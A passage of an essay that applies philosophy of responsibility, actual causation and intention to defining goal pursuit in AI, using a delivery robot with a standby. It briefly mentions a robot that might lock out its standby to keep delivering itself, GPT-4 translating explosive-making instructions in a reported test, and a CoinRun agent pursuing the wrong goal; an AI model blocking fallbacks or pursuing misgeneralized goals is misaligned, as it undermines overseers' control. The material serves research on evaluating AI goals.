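If responsibility doesn't require alternatives, something else must explain why Jones is responsible when he votes by himself but not when the implant takes over. Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control to explain this. A person has *regulative control* if she has alternatives. She has *guidance control* if the process that actually produced her action responds to reasons. In one of their examples, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls and steers to the right. If she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, her instructor would have made the car go right. Sally guides the car to the right even though she couldn't have made it go left.

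To apply their test to Jones, we identify the mechanism that produced his vote, his ordinary deliberation. We leave out the idle implant and ask whether this mechanism could have responded to stronger reasons for voting for Carter. There must be some possible situation in which Jones would have recognised such reasons and voted accordingly, even if he couldn't reach it with the implant in his head. If the implant had acted, a different mechanism would have produced the vote, and no reason for preferring Carter would have changed the result.

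A rough version of this test works well for the corridor robot. The robot goes left with probability 0.8 when the recipient is on the left and 0.2 when the recipient is on the right, a difference of 0.6. The difference is 0 for the coin-tossing robot and −0.6 for the robot that prefers the wrong door. None of these numbers depends on r, the standby's reliability. The robot that prefers the wrong door responds as strongly to the recipient's position as the original robot does, so a definition of goal pursuit must also take into account whether the response favours the goal.

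To apply the test, we have to decide what belongs to the mechanism. To save battery, the robot that knows about a reliable standby stops looking for the recipient. If the mechanism is only the robot's choice of door, it no longer responds to where the recipient is. But if it includes the robot's decision about whether to look, it still responds to how much battery looking uses and to the chance of a missed delivery. The broader description seems better for judging whether the robot is pursuing delivery, since the robot would look again if the standby became unreliable. But we can't determine which description to use just by leaving out the idle standby.

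### When only the outcome is assured

Black ensures that Jones will make a particular decision and act on it. The standby in the corridor ensures only that the parcel will arrive, and doesn't make the robot choose the right door. Similarly, the Go master who would take over from Filan would win the game without controlling Filan's choices. For these last two cases, philosophical work on responsibility for consequences is more relevant than work on responsibility for actions.

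Van Inwagen proposed that a person is responsible for a consequence only if she could have prevented it. This principle may hold even if Frankfurt is right that a person can be responsible for an action she could not have avoided. Because of the implant, Reagan gets one more vote whatever Jones decides, and one might hold Jones responsible for voting but not for Reagan's having the extra vote.

William Rowe offers a counterexample. You throw a switch that diverts a train from a safe track onto another, where it kills a dog. Unknown to you, Peter is ready to throw the switch if you don't. Rowe thinks you caused the dog's death and are responsible for it, although you couldn't have prevented it. This seems right, because Peter's readiness might reduce how much difference you made, but it doesn't explain why the train hit the dog.

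Failures to act seem harder to treat this way. In van Inwagen's example, Bob sees someone attacking a man outside his house and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. He doesn't know that every phone in the city is dead. Bob may be responsible for not trying to call, but he doesn't seem responsible for failing to call. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to swim out. He doesn't know that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. John can be blamed for not trying, but apparently not for failing to save the child.

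Fischer and Ravizza first concluded that responsibility for failing to act requires an alternative, while responsibility for acting doesn't. One explanation was that someone who does nothing has no action to guide, so the only control they can have is regulative control. Fischer and Ravizza later gave up this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that casts doubt on it. Luke, a lazy lifeguard, doesn't even consider saving a swimmer. If he had, an overwhelming fear would have paralysed him. The fear never arises, and Luke's own indifference seems to make him responsible for failing to act.

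In their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza analyse control over an outcome in two stages. The mechanism behind the person's behaviour must respond to reasons, and the outcome must depend on what she does with her body. When they check this dependence, they ignore interventions that would have happened only if she had acted differently. Peter's intervention is one of these, and without it the dog lives if you don't throw the switch, so you have guidance control over its death. The sharks are already in the water, so they aren't ignored. John wouldn't have saved the child by swimming out, so he lacks guidance control over the child's death.

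The robot passes the second stage because, without the standby's correction, the parcel would go missing if the robot took the wrong door. If both doors led into the same room, the parcel would arrive whichever door the robot chose, without any intervention, so the choice would give the robot no control over delivery. A conveyor belt behind the wrong door is a less clear case. It resembles a standby if it starts only when someone puts a parcel on it, but looks more like part of the building if it runs all day. Yet it would be strange for the robot's control over delivery to depend on whether the belt has a start sensor.

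### The driver who coasts downhill

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt returned to interventions that are available but not used, this time with the agent as the one ready to intervene. He was arguing against *causal theories of action*, which count a movement as an action if suitable mental states, such as a desire and a belief, caused it. But mental states can cause a movement by accident. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go on purpose.

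Frankfurt thought that a movement is an action when the person guides it while it is happening. He began with *purposive* behaviour, which adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise push it off course. The adjustments must come from a mechanism independent of whatever caused the disturbance. But not all purposive behaviour is action. As Carter notes, Frankfurt's example is a pupil that dilates when the light fades, which is purposive although the person doesn't guide it.

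In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci quotes the example for which this account is best known. A driver is coasting downhill and is happy with the car's speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or turns the wheel. The car's movement is still under his guidance, because he is ready and able to intervene more or less effectively. If he had fallen asleep, the car might have followed the same path without his guidance.

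The driver's unused fallback plan is therefore part of what makes the movement his, but Black's unused plan doesn't make Jones's action any less Jones's. Likewise, if the robot is ready to pass the parcel through a window when a door jams, this readiness is relevant to whether it guides the parcel to the recipient, even on days when the doors open. The standby's readiness isn't evidence of guidance by the robot, because the robot doesn't control the standby.

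Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's two papers are incompatible. In his version of Frankfurt's example, Black will make Jones kill Smith if Jones is about to do something else. If Black took over, Jones couldn't adjust or stop his movements, so by Frankfurt's 1978 account the killing wouldn't be Jones's action, and Jones wouldn't have killed Smith. Since Jones would also have been about to do something else, Di Nucci thinks there is a good case for saying that he would have avoided killing Smith. If so, Jones could have avoided what he did, which Frankfurt's example was meant to rule out.

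One might reply that Black could intervene briefly, like a passenger who grabs the wheel to make the car take an exit and then lets the driver continue. Di Nucci answers that Jones would go back to his original plan once he regained control, so Black would have to keep intervening, which amounts to taking over completely. This answer is reasonable if Jones's original intention survives. But Frankfurt also allowed Black to change what Jones decides, and Jones might then not want to return to his original plan. Di Nucci would then need to explain why the initial manipulation prevents Jones's later movements from being his own.

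Even if Di Nucci is right, his argument does not solve the problem for definitions of optimisation. Smith dies whether or not the killing would have been Jones's action, and the parcel arrives whether the robot or the standby delivers it.

Sally's driving lesson suggests a way to keep most of both accounts. Suppose a gust of wind pushes her car to the left and she steers back while the instructor does nothing. She can hold her course against disturbances, although the instructor would prevent her from choosing another course. Guidance in Frankfurt's sense seems to require only the ability to hold a course. Black can remove Jones's ability to choose differently without affecting his ability to carry out what he has chosen.

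But we can't identify who is performing an action just from who is ready to intervene. Di Nucci notes that by the 1978 account, Black seems to take part even when he stays idle, because he too is ready to intervene. The same would be true of a safety driver who watches a self-driving car all the way home without touching the wheel. It isn't absurd to say that she guides the car, but the software steers it. To find out why the car turned left at a junction, an evaluator still has to examine the process that turned it.

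Philosophers continue to revise the guidance account. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that recent versions are flawed and recommends an approach based on Elizabeth Anscombe's work. *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control* (Baril, 2020) starts from Frankfurt's related idea that agents endorse their own motives, but replaces actual endorsement with a disposition to endorse. On this view too, what an agent would do, but hasn't done, can count towards agency.

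### Delivery, or delivery by the robot?

The flicker objection has a close counterpart in debates about optimisation. Jones couldn't have avoided voting for Reagan, but he could have avoided voting for Reagan on his own. Similarly, a parcel delivered *by the robot* is a different outcome from a parcel delivered by anyone. A commenter made the same kind of change to the outcome by suggesting that Filan's Go player might want to win by himself, rather than just to win.

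If we describe the goal this way, the robot easily passes the removal test. It delivers the parcel itself with probability 0.8 and can't deliver anything when it is absent, so it scores 0.8 however reliable the standby is. But the robot that prefers the wrong door also passes, as it did without a standby, so we again need to compare them with the random robot to tell them apart.

We can count only the robot's own deliveries to measure what it contributed, without assuming that it wants to be the one that delivers the parcel. A football scout likewise counts a striker's goals without assuming that the striker cares more about scoring than about his team winning. Whether the robot's goal is "delivery" or "delivery by me" is a separate question.

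A robot that doesn't know about the standby gives us little evidence of whether it wants the parcel delivered or wants to deliver the parcel itself. As far as it can tell, the parcel will arrive only if it makes the delivery, so it would behave the same way with either goal. Its behaviour may differ once it learns about the standby. Suppose that after choosing the wrong door, the robot could come back and try the other one, but the standby would get there first. A robot that wants the parcel delivered has no reason to object, but one that wants to make the delivery itself has a reason to lock the standby out, which its supervisor would want to know.

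### Agency without responsibility

Frankfurt's examples rely partly on our willingness to blame Jones, and few people would blame a delivery robot in the same way. But the argument about explanation doesn't depend on whether we can hold the robot responsible. If the standby did nothing, it doesn't explain why the robot went to the left door.

Dung also separates agency from moral responsibility. He sets aside moral agency, which he describes as acting on moral reasons, because agency in general doesn't require it. His account begins with minimal goal-directedness, which requires a system to seek certain states in many situations and maintain them despite disturbances. In his modest sense of "seek", a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bacteria and chess engines qualify, but a table doesn't.

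A higher level of goal-directedness requires the system to represent the value of different outcomes and how its actions affect them, and to choose the action with the highest expected value. Dung contrasts this with *habitual control*, in which a system learns which actions tend to work well without representing the outcomes they produce. The corridor robot might calculate that the left door gives the best chance of delivery, or it might have learned to turn left when it sees someone on the left.

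His other four dimensions describe further abilities:

- Autonomy begins with being able to start acting without outside prompting. A highly autonomous system also learns about the world and can develop goals that its designer didn't give it.
- Efficacy, or acting on the world without help, is low in a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, but she may score highly on every other dimension.
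- Planning depends on how far ahead a system can make connected decisions, and on having learned that some outcomes are useful because they lead to others.
- Intentionality means acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system has this ability if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

Dung argues that a system needs some goal-directedness to score on any other dimension of agency. A robot that moves entirely at random may start by itself and push things over, but that doesn't make it an agent.

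An idle standby needn't change a system's goals or its ability to plan or reflect on reasons. It can lower the system's efficacy, though, because Dung reserves the highest level for systems that act successfully without human assistance or monitoring. By this standard, a delivery robot becomes less efficacious when a supervisor starts watching it, even if she never intervenes. This is a sensible measure of how independently a company has deployed the robot, but a lower score isn't evidence that the robot has become less directed towards delivery.

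Responsibility requires more than minimal agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a responsible person as a fitting target of attitudes such as praise, blame and resentment. It also notes that ignorance can excuse, as when Kurt takes John's lunch because he reasonably mistakes it for his own. Kurt still pursues the goal of eating lunch, perhaps with great determination, but he isn't to blame for the theft. People can also be responsible for results they never pursued. For example, a homeowner who neglects a dangerous sinkhole in her garden may be responsible for it.

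## Can a theory of causes and intentions credit the route that did the work?

When the robot picks the right door, it hands over the parcel and the standby does nothing. Most people would say that the robot caused the delivery, even if the standby would otherwise have made it a minute later. The removal test can't capture this, because it only compares how many parcels arrive with and without the robot. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on such cases for about fifty years. Their subject is *actual causation*, or what caused a particular event.

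### Preemption and overdetermination

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the best-known example of *preemption*, in which one cause produces the outcome and cuts off another that would have produced it. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle if hers hadn't. In *overdetermination*, neither cause cuts off the other. Halpern's example is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough. Researchers still use these two patterns as standard tests, as in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026).

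On the simplest counterfactual account, one event causes a second if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It fails in both cases, since the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw and the forest would have burned without the match.

In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a more flexible account. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* states it this way: an event causally depends on another if it wouldn't have occurred without the other, and a cause is anything linked to its effect by a chain of such dependences. This solves some cases of preemption. Suppose the standby needs several minutes to make a delivery, and switches itself off for the day as soon as it detects that the robot has chosen correctly. A minute later, the parcel is in the right room and the standby is off. The delivery depends on the parcel being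 in that room then, which depends on the robot's choice, so the robot is a cause of the delivery.

Suppose the standby stays on until the recipient has signed. If the parcel had gone astray at any point, the standby would have recovered it, so the delivery doesn't depend on any earlier step and there is no chain of dependence. Yet the robot does the same thing in both versions, so it is hard to accept that it causes the delivery in only one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption later led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically.

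In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Hall argues that the word "cause" covers two different relations. *Dependence* is the counterfactual relation behind the but-for test. *Production* is one event helping to bring about another. With a perfect standby, the robot produces the delivery, but the delivery doesn't depend on the robot. Conversely, if a guard turns away a thief who would have stolen the parcel, the delivery depends on the guard, but she doesn't produce it.

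This distinction explains why the removal test is the wrong way to decide which route produced an outcome, because the test measures dependence rather than production. But Hall admits that production is harder to characterise than dependence, so a definition of goal pursuit can't use the term without explaining it.

### Holding the standby idle

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes a natural remedy, which is to ask whether the effect would depend on the cause if we somehow ignored the backup. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl worked out an influential version of this idea in 2001. They updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. By the modified definition, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

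- X and the outcome both happened.
- There is some set of other variables W such that, if we hold W at the values it actually had and change X, the outcome doesn't happen.
- X contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no part of X meets the other two conditions alone.

In symbols, the second condition is [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where x′ is a value X didn't have, w is the actual value of W, and ¬φ means the outcome φ does not occur. If W is empty, this is the but-for test.

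To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we take it away while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, and the bottle stays whole. We can't show the same for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle, so the bottle still breaks without Billy's throw, whatever else we hold fixed.

The definition works just as well in the corridor. Suppose the recipient is on the left, the robot goes left, the standby stays idle and the parcel arrives. If we keep the standby idle and send the robot right instead, the parcel doesn't arrive, so the robot's choice caused the delivery. This result doesn't depend on the standby's reliability, r.

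When the robot chooses wrongly and the standby rescues the parcel, the standby's action causes the delivery. The robot's wrong choice does not, because the parcel would also have arrived if the robot had chosen correctly. With a perfect standby, the robot therefore causes about 80 of every 100 deliveries and the standby about 20. This is a sensible division of credit, unlike the marginal contributions of 0 and 0.2.

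The robot's choice affects delivery both through the door it enters and through the standby's response. We can isolate the path through the door by holding the standby idle while the robot makes a mistake. This may seem like cheating, since the real standby would have acted. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) concedes that fixing variables at their actual values looks somewhat ad hoc, but argues that it is useful for isolating one causal path. For example, we may think a lender can fairly consider an applicant's salary but not how reliable the applicant seems. To study the path through salary alone, we hold the impression of reliability fixed.

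The modified definition treats overdetermination differently from preemption. In the forest fire, we can't show that the match was a cause, because the lightning actually struck and the definition doesn't allow us to suppose otherwise. Only the lightning and the match together count as a cause, and each is part of that cause. The earlier versions allowed us to suppose that the lightning hadn't struck, so they counted each as a cause on its own. Halpern sees merit in both answers, but notes that the new version can distinguish a fire that needed both the lightning and the match from a fire that needed only one of them.

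### The choice of variables

The robot gets sole credit for the delivery only if the model includes a variable for whether the standby acted. Suppose an evaluator records only that a perfect standby was installed, that the robot chose correctly and that the parcel arrived. Her model has the same structure as the forest fire model. If she changes the robot's choice, the installed standby still guarantees delivery, so the robot's choice and the standby's presence count as two parts of one cause.

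Adding detail to a causal model can also make it count something as a cause when it shouldn't. In an example of Hall's that Halpern discusses, an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived anyway. If the model has one variable for which track the train took, flipping the switch isn't a cause of the arrival. But if it has separate variables for "the train went left" and "the train went right", we can hold fixed that the train didn't go left and undo the flip. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. The same would happen in a corridor where both doors lead into the same room.

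Halpern's remedy is to add judgements of *normality* and ignore imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened. A train that doesn't go left when the switch points left is abnormal, so we shouldn't use it to show that the flip was a cause. However, it is also abnormal for a reliable standby to stay idle when the robot makes a mistake, so applying the remedy strictly would take away the robot's credit as well.

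Andreas and Guenther (2022) think this is a general problem. They argue that counterfactual accounts solve preemption and overdetermination with a strategy that gives the wrong results for switches. Their own alternatives are also disputed. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) counts seven definitions they have proposed, and argues that one way of defending the latest would undermine their complaint about switches. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that it is useful.

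The modified definition is useful enough for judging a robot with a standby. The difficult cases mostly concern which imagined situations to allow. In the corridor example, we have a good reason to allow one in which the standby is idle, because we want to know what the robot contributed through the door.

### Degrees of responsibility

Causation in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number. They count the smallest number k of changes to the actual situation after which the outcome would depend on the cause in question. The *degree of responsibility* is then

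1 / (k + 1)

and it is 0 for anything that isn't a cause.

If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the result depends on every one of them. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The eleven degrees add up to 11/6. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out, the degree doesn't behave like a probability, and it isn't a share of the credit either.

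In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which cases we are willing to consider. It is 1 if we may hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. But Billy's aim is perfect, so we might refuse to consider a case in which he throws at an intact bottle and misses. We would then have to suppose that he didn't throw, which is one change, and Suzy's degree would be 1/2. Likewise, the corridor robot's degree is 1 if we may hold fixed that the standby is idle, and 1/2 if we have to suppose that it is disconnected. If there were a second perfect standby, we would have to suppose that both were disconnected, and the robot's degree would fall to 1/3.

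Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure *fault tolerance*, since the system fails without a component whose degree is 1. An engineer should therefore be pleased when the degree falls. But it falls because of what she has installed around the robot, and this doesn't indicate that the robot is pursuing delivery any less.

They also define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. This measure takes the agent's beliefs into account but by design ignores what the agent was trying to do.

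### Causing an outcome without pursuing it

Suppose Filan's liver clears some alcohol from his blood on Sunday night, he feels well enough to work on Monday, and his employer pays him. By the Halpern–Pearl definition, the liver's activity is an actual cause of the payment, even if his employer would otherwise have given him full sick pay. This is because the definition lets us treat the sick pay as unused when we ask whether he would have been paid without the liver's activity. The definition therefore credits the liver more readily than the removal test, which takes into account that he would have received the money anyway.

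The robot that goes to the wrong door four times in five raises the same problem. It still causes a fifth of the deliveries, and we can't tell from those deliveries that it tends to avoid the recipient. Conversely, a robot that tries to find the recipient but picks the wrong door doesn't cause a delivery that day, although delivery was its goal.

We can therefore use actual causation to determine which route brought about an outcome, but not whether anything was pursuing that outcome. That depends on whether the system acted *because* of the effect its action would have. Definitions of intention are attempts to make this "because" precise.

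Intention has no agreed definition. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and notes that a standard textbook described the attempt to define it as "the road to hell". Two proposals are particularly relevant here because both define intention by what an agent would do if an outcome were already settled.

### What would the agent do if the outcome were settled?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with an agent that has probabilities for how the world works and utilities for how things turn out. Suppose it performs action *a*. It intends to affect a set of outcomes if *a* would lose its advantage once those outcomes were settled:

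expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of the best alternative, with the outcomes fixed as *a* would have left them

The set must also be as small as possible, which keeps out side effects, but it sometimes needs more than one member. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would lose his reason only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends to affect both deaths.

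To intend a particular result, the agent must also think the result possible and rank it at least as high as any other it thinks possible. For example, a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung to cure his cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but she didn't intend his death.

The definition needs a list of alternatives, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the evaluator choose. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is not working, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. This choice seems reasonable for everyday explanations, but it brings back some of the difficulty of choosing a baseline for the removal test.

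*The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and four colleagues, builds on this definition. In its informal version, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. The definition also covers means, so a robot that has to obtain beans and avoid being switched off to fetch coffee intends those steps too.

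Ward and colleagues differ from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mainly in how they handle chance. They fix an outcome only in certain *settings*, each of which is one way all the chance factors could turn out. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and scores well when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app open, which gives the algorithm a high score regardless of the video. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only by falling asleep, because this is the best possible outcome, even though the algorithm can't influence it. Ward and colleagues get the more plausible result that the algorithm intends the viewing it causes and not the viewing that happens anyway.

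### Outcomes the agent thinks are guaranteed

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where the outcome is the same whatever policy the agent adopts. This is because fixing an outcome that was already certain changes nothing, so it can't remove the agent's reason for acting.

They also prove that an agent's decision is an actual cause of anything the agent intentionally causes, according to the agent's own model of the world. The proof shows that the outcome would have been different if the agent had decided differently, which is the but-for test again, applied to the world as the agent believes it to be. The Halpern–Pearl definition credits a preempting cause, but this result does not show that theirs does, because the proof holds no other variables fixed.

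Suppose the corridor has an infallible robot that always finds the recipient, and a standby that tries to deliver the parcel only if the robot stays away. The robot knows that the standby succeeds half the time. If we compare going only with staying away, the robot intentionally causes delivery only in settings where the standby would have failed. It therefore gets credit for intentionally delivering only half of the parcels, even though it carries every one to the door in the same way and for the same reason.

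This seems wrong, because the robot did carry the parcel. Ward and colleagues limit intention to certain settings partly to handle cases such as a spy who sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy didn't intentionally cause this, because his signal had no effect. But their definition doesn't distinguish an action that had no effect from one that preempted a backup.

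Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do better here. They average over all the possibilities before asking whether the robot would still go, so the robot intends delivery on every trip. But if the robot is certain that the standby will succeed, it also has no intention to affect delivery under their definition, because fixing the outcome in advance would change nothing.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of Frankfurt's example, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. They hold fixed that Black didn't persuade Jones, and remove the poisoning. Smith then survives, so the poisoning was an actual cause of his death. They measure blameworthiness partly by how much more likely the action made the outcome, so if Black is certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is 0. They still think he intends to kill Smith, which fits their formal definition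 of intention only if Jones himself is unsure about Black. If he were certain that Smith would die either way, the definition wouldn't count him as intending to affect the death.

Perhaps we should accept this for an agent that really is certain. A father who drives to school, knowing that his wife will otherwise collect their daughter, may be going for the sake of the drive home together, but he may also simply be going to collect her. If the drive is no trouble to him, this ordinary reason does not count under either definition, because he would have been just as well off staying at home.

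A definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff avoids the problem because it doesn't require the result to be in doubt. As *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) presents it, someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. However, the definition doesn't explain "because", and it is unclear how to apply it to machines. The paper considers *model-free* agents, which learn from rewards which actions to take without building a model of what the actions lead to. It suggests that training could play the part of belief by making rewarded actions more likely, but concedes that this may stretch the concept of belief too far.

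### When the robot should stay in its cupboard

Suppose a delivery is worth 1 to the infallible robot and making the trip subtracts 0.1, perhaps because of battery wear. Going guarantees delivery, so it is worth 0.9. If the robot waits, the standby delivers with probability r and the robot avoids the 0.1 loss, so waiting is worth r. The robot should go if r is below 0.9 and wait if it is above 0.9.

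| Standby's reliability r | Value of going | Value of waiting | What the robot does | Share of its deliveries it intentionally causes (Ward and colleagues' definition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | goes | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | goes | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.85 | goes | 15% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | waits | makes none |

The robot has the same goal in every row. It values a delivered parcel at 1 and a trip at −0.1, and only the reliability of the standby changes. At r = 0.95 the robot stays in its cupboard because it expects the parcel to arrive anyway, so inaction doesn't prove that a system lacks a goal.

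When the robot should stand down depends on the stakes and its own ability. If a delivery is worth V, a trip costs c and the robot succeeds with probability p, it should go when r is below p − c/V. If a trip costs 0.1, raising the parcel's value from 1 to 10 raises an infallible robot's threshold from 0.9 to 0.99. A robot that finds the right door only 80% of the time should stand down sooner, at 0.7 for a parcel worth 1.

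Whether the robot sets off depends on how reliable it *thinks* the standby is. If someone unplugged the standby without telling the robot, it would stay in its cupboard and no parcels would arrive. It would still have the goal of delivery but be mistaken about the standby. An evaluator could distinguish it from an indifferent robot by telling it that the standby was unplugged, since only a robot that cared about delivery would then have a reason to set off.

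A robot that knows r is 0.95 and sets off anyway gives up 0.05. Unless it has miscalculated, it must have another reason for going that is worth at least 0.05 to it.

The waiting robot does not intend delivery under either definition of intention. It would rather go if its battery were certain to stay full, so its intention in waiting is to save its battery. This explains why it waits, but leaves out the goal that would make it resume work if the standby failed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They define the intention *with which* an agent acts, and distinguish it from intentions for the future and from intentional mental states. To describe a system that leaves its work to a standby, we need a broader notion of goal than theirs.

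### Guaranteeing an outcome as a test

Ward and colleagues turned their definition into a test that doesn't require knowing what a system believes or wants. The evaluator guarantees an outcome, as a perfect fallback would, and observes whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting.

They applied this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. One trained agent ran to the end of the level even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. It did this even though it was guaranteed to get the coin, so the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for running to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, didn't run to the end when the coin was right in front of it, so by the test it did intend to get the coin.

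*The Reasons that Agents Act* also reports demonstrations with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek medical help.

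In another demonstration, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It began hinting at a yellow fruit, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. When they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first, then "banana".

The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives and stopped when it learned that he already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or naming it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding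 harm than to being helpful. Either way, the sentence meant to guarantee the outcome also gave the model other information. This is a serious problem for tests that change a language model's prompt, though these few exchanges don't show how often it occurs.

The test can also miss an intention. Ward and colleagues prove that it matches their definition of intention if the system always chooses the best available policy and keeps its present policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternatives. A robot that loses nothing by making trips doesn't meet the second condition. With a perfect standby, it does equally well by delivering parcels or staying at home, so it may keep delivering them. The test would then suggest that it had never been trying to deliver them.

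Researchers have continued to use the definition, sometimes for a different purpose. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates it in plain words but assesses intent at the level of design, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. This is a sensible way to judge what developers meant to build, but it is less helpful for finding out what a trained system pursues. The CoinRun agent, for example, ignored the coin even though it was trained on a game whose goal was to collect it.

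## Is readiness to use other means the mark of a goal?

Theories of actual causation explain what caused a single delivery, whereas the engineers and biologists who tried to define goals in the 1940s looked at how a system behaves across many situations. They thought a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and finds another route when something blocks the first. On this view, a fallback plan is some of the best evidence that a system has a goal.

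### Torpedoes, beetles and steam engines

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted a notion of purpose that would apply to both animals and machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They studied an object's inputs and outputs and ignored its inner organisation. They called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful because it uses *negative feedback*, meaning that its remaining error controls what it does next. If the ship turns, the error grows and the torpedo turns too. They didn't call a clock purposeful, because although someone designs it for a purpose, its movement isn't heading for any particular final state.

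In *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), a chapter reprinted from his 1945 book, the marine biologist E. S. Russell described goal-directed activity in a similar way, though he thought that only living things have goals. In his account, action usually continues until the animal reaches its goal, and stops when it does. If one method fails, the animal may try others or make more use of those it has left. One of his examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube. When an experimenter directs a stream of irritating particles at it, it bends away. If this doesn't help, it reverses the current that draws in water, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. Sometimes it reverses the current before it tries bending away.

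Russell admitted that a stone rolling downhill also ends up in a definite place. He thought living things were different because they use alternative means and overcome difficulties. For example, a dung beetle that has lost both hind legs pushes its ball with its middle legs and the stumps.

The philosophers of science Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel turned such observations into definitions that didn't mention goals or purposes. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, states the two main ideas as follows:

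- *Plasticity*: a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
- *Persistence*: a system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if, when internal or external disturbances within a certain range occur, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system didn't compensate. In the simplest version of the theory, to have a goal is to be plastic and persistent. The designer's intentions don't determine the system's goal, and Rosenblueth and Wiener later pointed out that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm.

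Nagel gave a more formal version, which Tugby's *Teleology* sets out in detail. We choose a goal state G, list the parts of the system that affect whether it is in G, and give each part a variable for its current state. A *primary variation* is a change in one variable that would take the system out of G if the others stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if its parts then change so that it stays in G, returns to it or at least moves towards it. In the corridor, G might be "on course for the recipient". A slip of the left wheel would by itself send the robot into the wall, but the steering corrects the error. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, because a system is more strongly directed the wider the range of variations it can correct for.

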